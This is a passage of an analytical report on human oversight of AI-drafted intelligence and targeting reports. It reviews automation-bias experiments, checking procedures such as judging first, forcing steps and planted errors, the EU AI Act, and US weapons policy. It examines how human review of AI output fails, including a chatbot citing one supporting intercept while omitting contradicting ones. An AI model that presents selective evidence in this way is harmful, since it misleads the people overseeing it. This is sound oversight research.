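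Suppose a summary makes ten claims, each with its own citation, and three of the citations don't support their claims. A reader who opens one citation at random has a 30% chance of finding a problem, and one who opens three has a 71% chance of finding at least one. A spot check is therefore a reasonable way to decide whether to trust a summary, but it doesn't verify the claims whose sources the reader didn't open. If one claim could start a boarding operation, the reader should open its source first.

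A source can also support the text and still mislead. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who gave up a correct diagnosis nearly always thought a cited source supported the model. They may have misread the source, or it may have been accurate but irrelevant to the patient. A chatbot can cite one intercept that suggests a weapons shipment and omit three that contradict it. The reader can discover the omission only by searching beyond the sources the system selected.

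Citations are quicker to check when they lead to the exact passage. If a reader has to search an 80-page manifest for one container, checking the citation takes nearly as long as investigating the claim from scratch, and the maze experiments suggest that people will then often skip it. A link to the right line might take ten seconds to check, although the reader may also need the surrounding pages to understand it.

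### People and AI combined

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. That shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is usually considered small. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation did not significantly change this shortfall.

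The average combines very different results. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with AI 69%. People made the AI's results worse because they couldn't tell when to overrule it. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI 90%. Overall, combining people and AI tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and worsen them when the AI was better.

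If an AI system is already more accurate than the operators who review its output, the meta-analysis suggests that they may make that output worse on average. But some errors matter more than others. A reviewer who wrongly rejects ten detections of parked lorries but stops one mistaken strike may be worth having, even though they would do badly on a score that counts all errors equally.

The finding about explanations and confidence is also an average over displays of very different quality, so it doesn't contradict the pilots' success with changing confidence information or the benefit of highlighted paths in large mazes. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues included date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they contain little evidence on today's chatbots or on citations that open at the exact passage. An operator who can order another satellite picture also has a way to resolve doubt that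 people judging hotel reviews on a screen didn't have.

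## Which working procedures make people check better?

Whatever the screen shows, an organisation can decide who looks at the evidence first, what analysts practise on, who answers for mistakes and which items get a second reader. Several of these procedures have better experimental support than a plain origin label, but most take extra time or reduce the AI's benefit.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

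People who see an AI's answer first may treat it as the starting point for their own, which psychologists call anchoring. Recording their own answer first should prevent this. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's findings and could change their answers.

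When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. The researchers also separately analysed findings on which they expected experts to agree, so that the right answer was fairly certain. When the AI was wrong about these, radiologists who saw its answer from the start were right 62% of the time, compared with 66% for those who judged first. When the AI was right, the figures were 96% and 94%. Anchoring would produce these differences, but with so few radiologists, the gap when the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance.

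Comparing findings the AI flagged with those it narrowly left unflagged gives stronger evidence. The AI put a red triangle next to findings it was at least 60% confident in. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 20% of findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it, although the AI's confidence was nearly the same. Radiologists who made their own judgments first reported 25% and 40%. Their 15-point jump probably reflects real differences between the findings, since they had mostly made up their minds before any triangle appeared. The triangles therefore probably caused about half of the other group's 28-point jump.

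Judging first took no longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who judged first made little use of the AI. After seeing its findings, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with it. The AI alone was 94% accurate, while these radiologists ended up 90% accurate and still disagreed with it on 11% of findings, so the AI must have been right in roughly two thirds of those disagreements. They found its help useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group.

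Judging first therefore seems to protect people from an AI's mistakes partly by making them ignore the AI. This is worthwhile if people are at least as accurate as the AI, or if following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

The radiologists who judged first were also less likely to want a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. For critical findings that they saw and the AI had not flagged, they would have asked a colleague 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest automatically sending such disagreements to a second person, or asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with the AI on a critical finding. However, a radiologist in a hurry can avoid the paperwork by agreeing. Asking for a reason whether they agree or disagree would remove that incentive.

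### Steps that force people to think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision so the person has to think it through. Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with AI advice. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

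Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer. When the AI was wrong, participants found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion straight away, 27% if they had to take one of these steps first, and 49% if they had no AI at all. These steps also reduced how often participants followed the AI's wrong suggestion, from 64% to 48%.

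The forcing steps prevented some over-reliance, but people would still have done much better on these meals without the AI. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, but the experiment was too small to establish that the button works as well as the 30-second wait. If it does, the button is the obvious choice for an office with a long queue.

Across all meals, participants found the right ingredient about as often with forcing steps (57%) as without them (56%). Since the steps helped when the AI was wrong, they must have lowered accuracy a little when it was right. The published averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. If these rates held for an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, people would be right about 65% of the time with a forcing step and 69% without one. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, but it is a reason to reserve forcing steps for the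 few decisions where a wrong answer would have very serious consequences.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy demanding mental work with those who enjoy it less, based on a questionnaire. Their strict score counted an answer as correct only if it named both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised this score from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such work. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient, which for an analyst is more like noticing that a claim is false than also working out what is true.

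Participants rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences were not significant. Participants who rated a system higher for trust and preference tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. As with explanations, staff may not catch the most errors with the version they prefer.

### Practising with a system that fails

Seeing a system fail can affect people more than hearing that it might. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students ran the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft with an automated aid that raised the alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and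 the experimenters gave feedback so that the students would notice the misses.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it. The first group seems to have learned as much from one real failure as the second had learned from the training.

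This training did not protect students from false diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of all the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had earlier run the reverse experiment, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. According to Bahner and colleagues, those students later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when it reported nothing. Analysts who use AI summaries would therefore need to practise both on summaries that contain a false claim and on summaries that leave out an important record.

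A fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was false. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people don't consult easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and still follow the system. These students may have had the strong form, or they may have misread the instruments. Either way, a procedure that gets people to open the source would not have helped them, because they needed more practice at interpreting what they saw.

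Only 23 students completed the experiment. They took the test right after training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. That is compatible with these results, because even the trained students missed some faults. The training is fairly easy to provide. The students practiced with the aid for three 20-minute blocks, and an agency could collect examples from its own system's mistakes.

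### Accountability for accuracy

People who expect to justify a decision may gather more evidence before they make it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students on a simulated flying task. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, did not have the same benefit.

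*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a smaller experiment in which 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among participants who were accountable for their performance. Perhaps the accountable participants relied less on the aid when it kept making mistakes.

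However, the airline pilots whom Mosier and colleagues made accountable did not perform significantly better. Pilots may already feel so responsible for their aircraft that being held accountable in an experiment adds little. Intelligence analysts are also professionals, so they could resemble the pilots more than the students.

How well people check probably depends a great deal on what they are held accountable for. An agency that counts how many reports each analyst issues per shift is holding analysts accountable for speed. If it punishes them only for passing on false claims, it gives them a reason to block true ones, so accountability for accuracy has to cover both mistakes. Holding someone responsible for a claim about an intercept is also of little use if they have no permission to open it, since they can only reread the report or refuse to sign it.

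### Planted errors

Many airports test their baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how this method, called threat image projection, measures how well screeners detect threats. It also makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Rarity matters because people miss a larger share of targets when few bags contain one, as in the earlier experiment with simulated bags.

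In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a way to reduce this effect. They gave people short bursts of bags in which targets were common and told them after each answer whether they were right. They remained more willing to report a target in later stretches, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. This usually increases false alarms too, which in an airport means opening more bags by hand.

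An agency could insert false claims into some of the AI-drafted reports that a reviewer checks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports contain a serious error, and the agency adds 20 reports with planted errors. The share of reports containing an error rises from 1% to about 3%. If the reviewer catches 12 of the 20 planted errors, the agency can estimate that the reviewer catches about 60% of similar real ones. With so few test items, the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. With 200 planted errors spread over several months and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to about 53% to 67%. Checking 200 extra reports at three minutes each takes ten hours.

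Planting errors only works if they resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, point out that some of the threat images inserted into X-ray scans at airports look artificial, which could undermine the method. Screeners may learn to recognise the fakes without getting better at finding bombs. Likewise, an error planted in a report should be a fluent, plausible claim that its source does not support. An analyst who has learned to spot wrong dates and misspelled names may still accept such a claim.

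Evidence from baggage screening makes it plausible that planted errors would keep analysts more alert, but reading a report is a very different task from searching a picture. Planting errors in intelligence reports is also more dangerous than planting them in pictures of suitcases, because somebody might act on a planted error. The software should reveal each planted error as soon as the reviewer has decided, and block the report from leaving the reviewer's queue.

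### Using AI scores to direct attention

The largest trial of a working procedure is MASAI, from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations with the highest score, and one read the rest. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

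*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared this procedure with ordinary double reading in almost 106,000 women. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one, or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers.

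Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. An earlier analysis of the trial found that the new procedure cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). None of the smaller experiments above showed both a large time saving and better detection.

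It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from directing attention, because the trial tested the allocation of readers together with the help in finding suspicious areas. That help could account for most of the extra cancers found, while the allocation certainly explains much of the saved work. If the software gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist looks at the image and may expect to find nothing. The trial followed the women after screening to measure whether this happened too often.

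An intelligence agency would find this harder to copy. Its software would need to score how likely a report is to be wrong, or how much harm an error could do, and the agency may never learn which reports were wrong. The Swedish software scored the risk of cancer, not the chance that it had made a mistake. An agency could still assign a second checker to reports that could lead to the use of force or whose main claim has only one source. It should also do the same for a random sample of the others, since otherwise it won't discover what its scores miss.

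### A procedure for one report

Suppose a chatbot drafts an intelligence report from 300 documents. One of the report's 12 claims is that an armed group has moved two rocket launchers into a warehouse, and a commander is considering a strike on the warehouse that night. An agency could combine the better-supported ideas into a four-part procedure.

1. **A label that travels with the text.** Software marks every paragraph that AI drafted, in the way that US agencies mark classified paragraphs. The mark tells the reader that the other three steps apply.
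2. **A link from each claim to its raw source.** The link opens the exact passage, picture or intercept. The software won't release a report in which a claim has no link.
3. **A named checker who did not write the report.** For the claim about the launchers, the checker opens the satellite picture before reading the draft and writes down what it shows. They then compare this with the draft, and any disagreement goes to a third person. The checker answers for accuracy, and the agency does not count how many reports they clear.
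4. **A hold on action.** Nobody may carry out the strike until someone has independently verified one decisive claim.

In the third step, the checker has a separate task and must produce something in writing, rather than just adding a second signature. This is because working with a partner made no difference to the errors of students in Skitka's study, who shared a single task. It is only an inference that this arrangement would work better.

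The commander's staff can find the decisive claim by asking which one, if false, would make them call off the strike. Here, it is the claim that the launchers are in the warehouse. A new drone picture examined by a person would be good confirmation. The satellite picture that the checker opened is weaker evidence, because the chatbot selected it and may have left out a later one showing the launchers leaving. In the case of the Chinese cargo ship, the decisive claim was about what the hold contained.

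| Step | Experimental support | When minutes matter |
|---|---|---|
| Label on each paragraph | None for better checking; it tells staff which rules apply | Keep, since software adds it |
| Link to each source | Easier checking reduced over-reliance in large mazes; its use in intelligence reports is inference | Keep, but open only the link for the decisive claim |
| Checker looks at the source first | Some, from radiologists and online volunteers | Keep for the decisive claim only |
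| Checker answers for accuracy | Mixed: it helped students but not airline pilots | Keep the name; ask for the written reasons later |
| Hold until confirmation | Inference; a nearly unavoidable drug alert changed doctors' behaviour but delayed some treatment | Keep for actions that nobody can undo |

At three minutes per claim, checking all 12 takes 36 minutes. Checking only the decisive claim takes three minutes, plus the time needed to get independent evidence. If a drone is already nearby to collect that evidence, a commander with ten minutes can still have the decisive claim checked. The other 11 can wait until the next morning, when errors will still be worth finding because other analysts may copy the claims.

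The hold is the step with the most serious downside. In an invented example, 100 such reports a year support a strike, and the decisive claim is false in five of them. Confirmation takes 20 minutes and exposes four of the five. In three of the other 95 cases, the launchers leave during those 20 minutes and later fire on someone. The hold has then prevented four strikes on the wrong building and allowed three attacks. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how many people the strikes would have killed and how many the attacks did kill, so an agency can't settle that by measuring accuracy alone.

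The agency can reduce this drawback by applying the hold only to actions that nobody can undo. The same unconfirmed report is a good reason to move soldiers out of the launchers' range at once, because they can move back if the claim is false. It can also justify sending the drone.

Sometimes there will be no independent evidence and no time to get any. If the launchers are about to fire, the commander may reasonably decide that waiting is more dangerous than being wrong. The procedure should then let a named officer override the hold after reading a statement that nobody has confirmed the decisive claim. Someone should check the claim after every override, and the agency should keep count of them. If officers override the hold most of the time, either confirmation takes too long or the hold covers too many kinds of action.

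## What do the rules on human oversight require, and can a person meet them?

Some laws and policies require human oversight, meaning that a person must monitor an AI system, question its output and overrule it when necessary. The best-known rules are Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers civilian uses, and US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons. Both leave out much of the information that operators now get from AI and act on.

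### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many in policing, border control and medicine. Developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
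- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt the system, for instance with a stop button

Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally applied them from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as those in policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

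The clause on automation bias only requires developers to enable people to be aware of the bias. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should require no more than this. They also argue that, by focusing on developers, the law neglects workplace causes of the bias, such as a heavy workload. The experiments support their doubts about awareness. Learning about automation bias helped Skitka's students somewhat, but similar training had no detectable effect on professional aircrews.

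Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, if lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can put someone in jail.

The word "separately" matters, since working in pairs did not reduce the students' errors. But two officers who separately compare the same photographs still rely on the same evidence. Suppose the software returns 100 wrong matches, 40 of them convincing look-alikes, and each officer wrongly confirms three quarters of the look-alikes and none of the others. The first officer confirms 30 wrong matches. If the second officer's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, the second would confirm only 9 of those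 30. But all 30 are look-alikes, so the second officer confirms three quarters of them, or about 22.

Article 26 addresses part of this problem. It bars police from taking a decision that has adverse legal effects for someone based solely on a match from recorded footage. This is closer to Detroit's current rule, which requires officers to have independent evidence before they seek a warrant.

Whether a system counts as "high-risk" under the Act depends largely on what it is intended for. A detective who asks a general office chatbot to summarise a case file may well be using a tool that Article 14 doesn't cover, even if the summary leads to an arrest.

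### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas (2026) reports for CNN, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that the directive is still in effect and leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open.

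A Pentagon official told CNN that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means a person approves each attack, which the directive doesn't require. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action after someone activates it. It doesn't ban these weapons, but senior officials must review some of them before the military develops or fields them. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to activate the weapon.

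Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise the directive for not covering decision-support systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They think policymakers have neglected these systems on the mistaken assumption that software that only gives advice does not affect the user's judgement. In their view, the software narrows the options before the user sees them.

The boundary can look arbitrary. The directive covers a weapon that points out possible targets to its own operator. But if separate software puts a building on a target list and a pilot bombs it a day later, the directive sets no standard for checking the list.

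The law of armed conflict still applies to decision-support systems. Whatever technology commanders use, they must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, including trying to verify that a target is military. A commander who receives an unlabelled report therefore already has some duty to check it, although what is feasible depends on the time and evidence available.

Extending the directive to all military "AI" would create a different problem, because the term covers systems that have to be checked in different ways. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one type of system often don't apply to another, and that rules should specify both the system and whether it advises, recommends or acts. For example, a linguist can check a machine translation of an intercept, and an analyst can check a warehouse that software nominates as a target.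 But nobody has time to check software as it steers a missile in its last few seconds, so testers have to check it beforehand.

### Rules for checking AI output

CNN's sources on the Chinese cargo ship said different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The Maritime Executive reports their narrower claim that no standardised joint guidelines exist for catching AI mistakes in target selection. One source told CNN there was "no real guidance" for how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces, Hindustan Times reports.

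These claims are about common guidance, so they can be true even though many separate rules exist. The intelligence directives on sourcing apply to a chatbot's claims as much as to an informant's. The Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI require personnel to exercise appropriate judgement and care. US targeting doctrine has a step for vetting the intelligence behind a target, and another for validating that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law.

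The public rules don't appear to include instructions for how an analyst should check a chatbot's factual claim, such as which records to open or when a second person must look at them. Individual commands may have such instructions, and some could be classified. The sources' claim is therefore plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that effective oversight depends on four things: enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. For an operator under time pressure, these can be restated as five practical conditions, which the table applies to the officials who received the report on the Chinese ship.

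| Condition | What the officials needed | What an "AI-generated" label supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The manifest and intercepts, and some idea of how often the chatbot misreads such records | Only the fact that AI was involved |
| Time | Enough to reach the analyst and open the records before the boarding | None, though it can help readers decide what to check first |
| Skill | The ability to interpret intercepts and recognise an unsupported conclusion | None |
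| Authority | The power to hold the operation or send the report back | None, unless a rule grants this power over labelled items |
| Motive | A reason to accept a delay, and perhaps a superior's annoyance | A reminder, which repetition can weaken |

Meeting some of the conditions doesn't make up for missing another. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia and killed three people. The CIA had meant to select a Yugoslav arms-procurement office a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, its director, later told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the location and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead. The officer had the skill and motive to question the target, but not the authority to stop the attack.

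The other reviewers in that case checked the target against databases that still listed the embassy at its old address, so their checks reinforced the error. A label on the target file would not have corrected the databases.

Information about the system also differs from information about the item. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, suggest that commanders ask what a decision-support system is supposed to do, whether its data support its conclusions, and how its operators understand its output. They warn that people are more likely to use a chatbot for untested tasks when it seems able to help with everything. In the ship case, a commander who asked these questions before the war, when there was time, might have learned that nobody had measured how well the chatbot read cargo manifests.

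Using an AI system may also weaken the skills needed to oversee it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that analysts who repeatedly defer to AI recommendations may become worse at making complex assessments themselves. If so, a person who could oversee the system in its first year may be unable to in its fifth, even though the oversight policy hasn't changed.

Article 14 and its companion article address a reviewer's information, skill and authority fairly directly, but not the time they have. A police force could appoint a trained officer with full authority to reject matches and still give them 300 matches to review in an hour. "Necessary support" could arguably include enough time, though the Act sets no minimum.

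### "Humans make decisions"

US officials respond to concerns about AI in targeting by saying that people are in charge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for lawful use lies "with the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself".

This position is reasonable because a court-martial cannot try software, and a commander who could blame a chatbot would have less reason to question it. A clear rule on responsibility also works in an emergency, when there is no time to work out who contributed what.

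But a person can make the final decision and be fully responsible for it without being able to tell whether the information behind it is true. The officials who prepared to board the Chinese ship were in this position until they looked more closely. Critics of human oversight mostly ask how well the person in charge can decide, and Hegseth's statement describes only who that person is.

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, two days before CNN published its report on the ship, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance argued that an approval button doesn't amount to control unless the person has the information, time and ability to challenge the system. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan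 body of the House of Representatives, held the hearing. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university.

Her conditions match what the experiments suggest, but she was giving expert opinion and offered no new evidence about how officers review targets. The witness list included no serving Pentagon official who could have described the process.

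Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that adding a person at the end of a process may give only the appearance of control. She borrows the phrase "ornamental rather than meaningful" for such a role. Bode prefers to examine all the people who shape a system's output, including those who prepare its data and test it. Someone taking this approach would have traced the Belgrade error to the maintenance of the databases, where somebody could have corrected it without time pressure. But the approach can spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels it.

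### People also make mistakes

Defenders of military AI reply that people also make serious mistakes without it, as in the Belgrade bombing, where no modern AI system chose the target. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that AI is only as good as its data, just as people are. It therefore makes sense to compare operators who use AI with operators who don't, and the lung-pathology and emergency-medicine trials show that AI can improve people's decisions overall.

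This is a strong argument against requiring AI to be perfect, but a weaker defence of a particular oversight arrangement. Even if AI halves the number of wrong targets, the reviewer may catch none of those that remain, and commanders who believe the reviewer is catching them will authorise strikes they would otherwise have questioned.

Defenders also say that AI speeds up routine analysis, giving people more time for difficult cases. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes Admiral Cooper of Central Command as saying that AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise" and make smarter decisions faster.

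Commanders decide whether any time AI saves goes to difficult cases. Suppose a team has 100 hours to assess 100 possible targets, 20 of them difficult, and spends an hour on each. If AI cuts the work on a routine target to 15 minutes, the 80 routine targets take 20 hours, which leaves four hours for each difficult one. But the commander could instead ask for 400 targets in the same 100 hours, and the difficult ones would then get 15 minutes each instead of an hour.

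The public evidence suggests that the US military used at least some of the gain to carry out more strikes. General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command before Cooper, said his command had built a system that let it strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, Lyngaas reports. He said the difficulty of gathering and analysing data had limited the pace in Afghanistan. The military may also have added reviewers, so the higher pace alone doesn't prove that each target received less attention.

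### Oversight that legitimises a faulty system

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and finds that they typically restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, require that a person be free to overrule it, or demand that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect. He says the policies then do harm by making faulty or controversial algorithms seem safe to use, and by letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

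A police force might want to buy software that wrongly flags one person in five as dangerous. Without a human reviewer, the purchase might cause an outcry. If the force promises that an officer will review each flag, the purchase may go ahead, even though nobody has tested whether officers can spot the wrong flags. On Green's account, the promise of review makes it easier to adopt a system that the force should have rejected.

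Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would review this evidence before the agency could adopt the system. This would move much of the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too sweeping if it means that reviewers never help. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study kept most of their correct diagnoses when the model was wrong, and people and AI did better together at identifying birds. But results varied so much between tasks that an agency can't assume its own reviewers will do as well. Requiring a test is therefore reasonable even if one is more optimistic than Green.

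Public review would be difficult for classified systems, though an inspector general or a congressional committee could examine the evidence privately. Delay is a more serious problem. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the staff it assists, people may suffer from human errors while the agency gathers its evidence.

### Blame for failures that operators can't prevent

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that after an accident in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame even when that person had little control over what happened. Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology.

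One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel had gone out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. A presidential commission found that the operators' actions had made the accident serious, but it also identified poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room as causes.

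A "Human reviewed" label can mislead readers in a similar way if it records only that someone pressed a button. After a failure, the same record identifies that person as the one who should have caught the error.

Elish doesn't show that operators always take the blame, and sometimes they deserve it. An analyst who has the manifest open but doesn't read it has failed to do something they could have done. Senior officials can also take the blame. In the case of the nonexistent football match, the chief constable of West Midlands Police retired after the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him.

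Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that involves AI-recommended targets. This would prevent everyone from assuming that someone else had checked. But if that person lacks the time or access to examine the target, the rule will create the position that Elish describes.

### Who is responsible for an item marked "verify"?

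A line such as "AI-generated, verify before use" can certainly make it easier to blame the reader. Whether it should depends on what the reader could have done. Three people might receive the report on the ship with this line at the top:

- **An analyst with the manifest on a second screen.** Checking takes three minutes, and the analyst doesn't do it. The analyst deserves much of the blame.
- **A commander with ten minutes and no access to the intercepts.** The commander can't verify the claim personally but can call the analyst. If the commander acts without calling, it is fair to criticise that omission, but not the failure to open records they couldn't open.
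- **A boarding-party leader who reads the report in the helicopter.** This person can neither check the claim nor delay the operation. The instruction to verify gives them a duty they can't carry out.

A comparable principle in US product-liability law generally prevents a manufacturer from relying on a warning about a dangerous machine if it could reasonably have designed the danger out. By analogy, an agency that could have linked each claim to its source, or kept uncited claims from going out, shouldn't be excused by the word "verify". The analogy isn't exact, because an agency at war may have no safer alternative in time.

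The label can also affect how investigators judge the reader's decision. Corn said an inquiry into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output. A commander could argue that they reasonably took an unlabelled report in the standard format for an analyst's work, but a label makes that defence harder. If every report is labelled and nearly all are accurate, though, the commander could argue that acting on them was normal and that nobody expected otherwise.

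More specific wording would divide responsibility more fairly. "Verify before use" doesn't specify who should check, what they should check or whether anyone already has. A label could instead read, "The claim about nuclear components comes from a chatbot. No one has compared it with the manifest. The issuing analyst must do so before release." This wording makes the analyst responsible for a task they can perform, and gives the commander a reason to send the report back if no one has done the check.

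Labels sometimes move responsibility towards the sender. If an agency requires its software to label AI-surfaced information and someone removes the label, that person is responsible for misleading later readers. The agency is responsible if its software never recorded where the information came from.

Investigators need that record to assign responsibility. After the strike on the school in Minab, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether AI had identified the building as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams. By May it was still unclear whether AI had played any part. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), a commentary that calls for limits on such systems, describes an earlier case in which the department said it could not determine whether the military had used AI in 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly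 killed civilians. An origin label stored with each item would help investigators determine whether AI was used, even if no commander had acted on the label.
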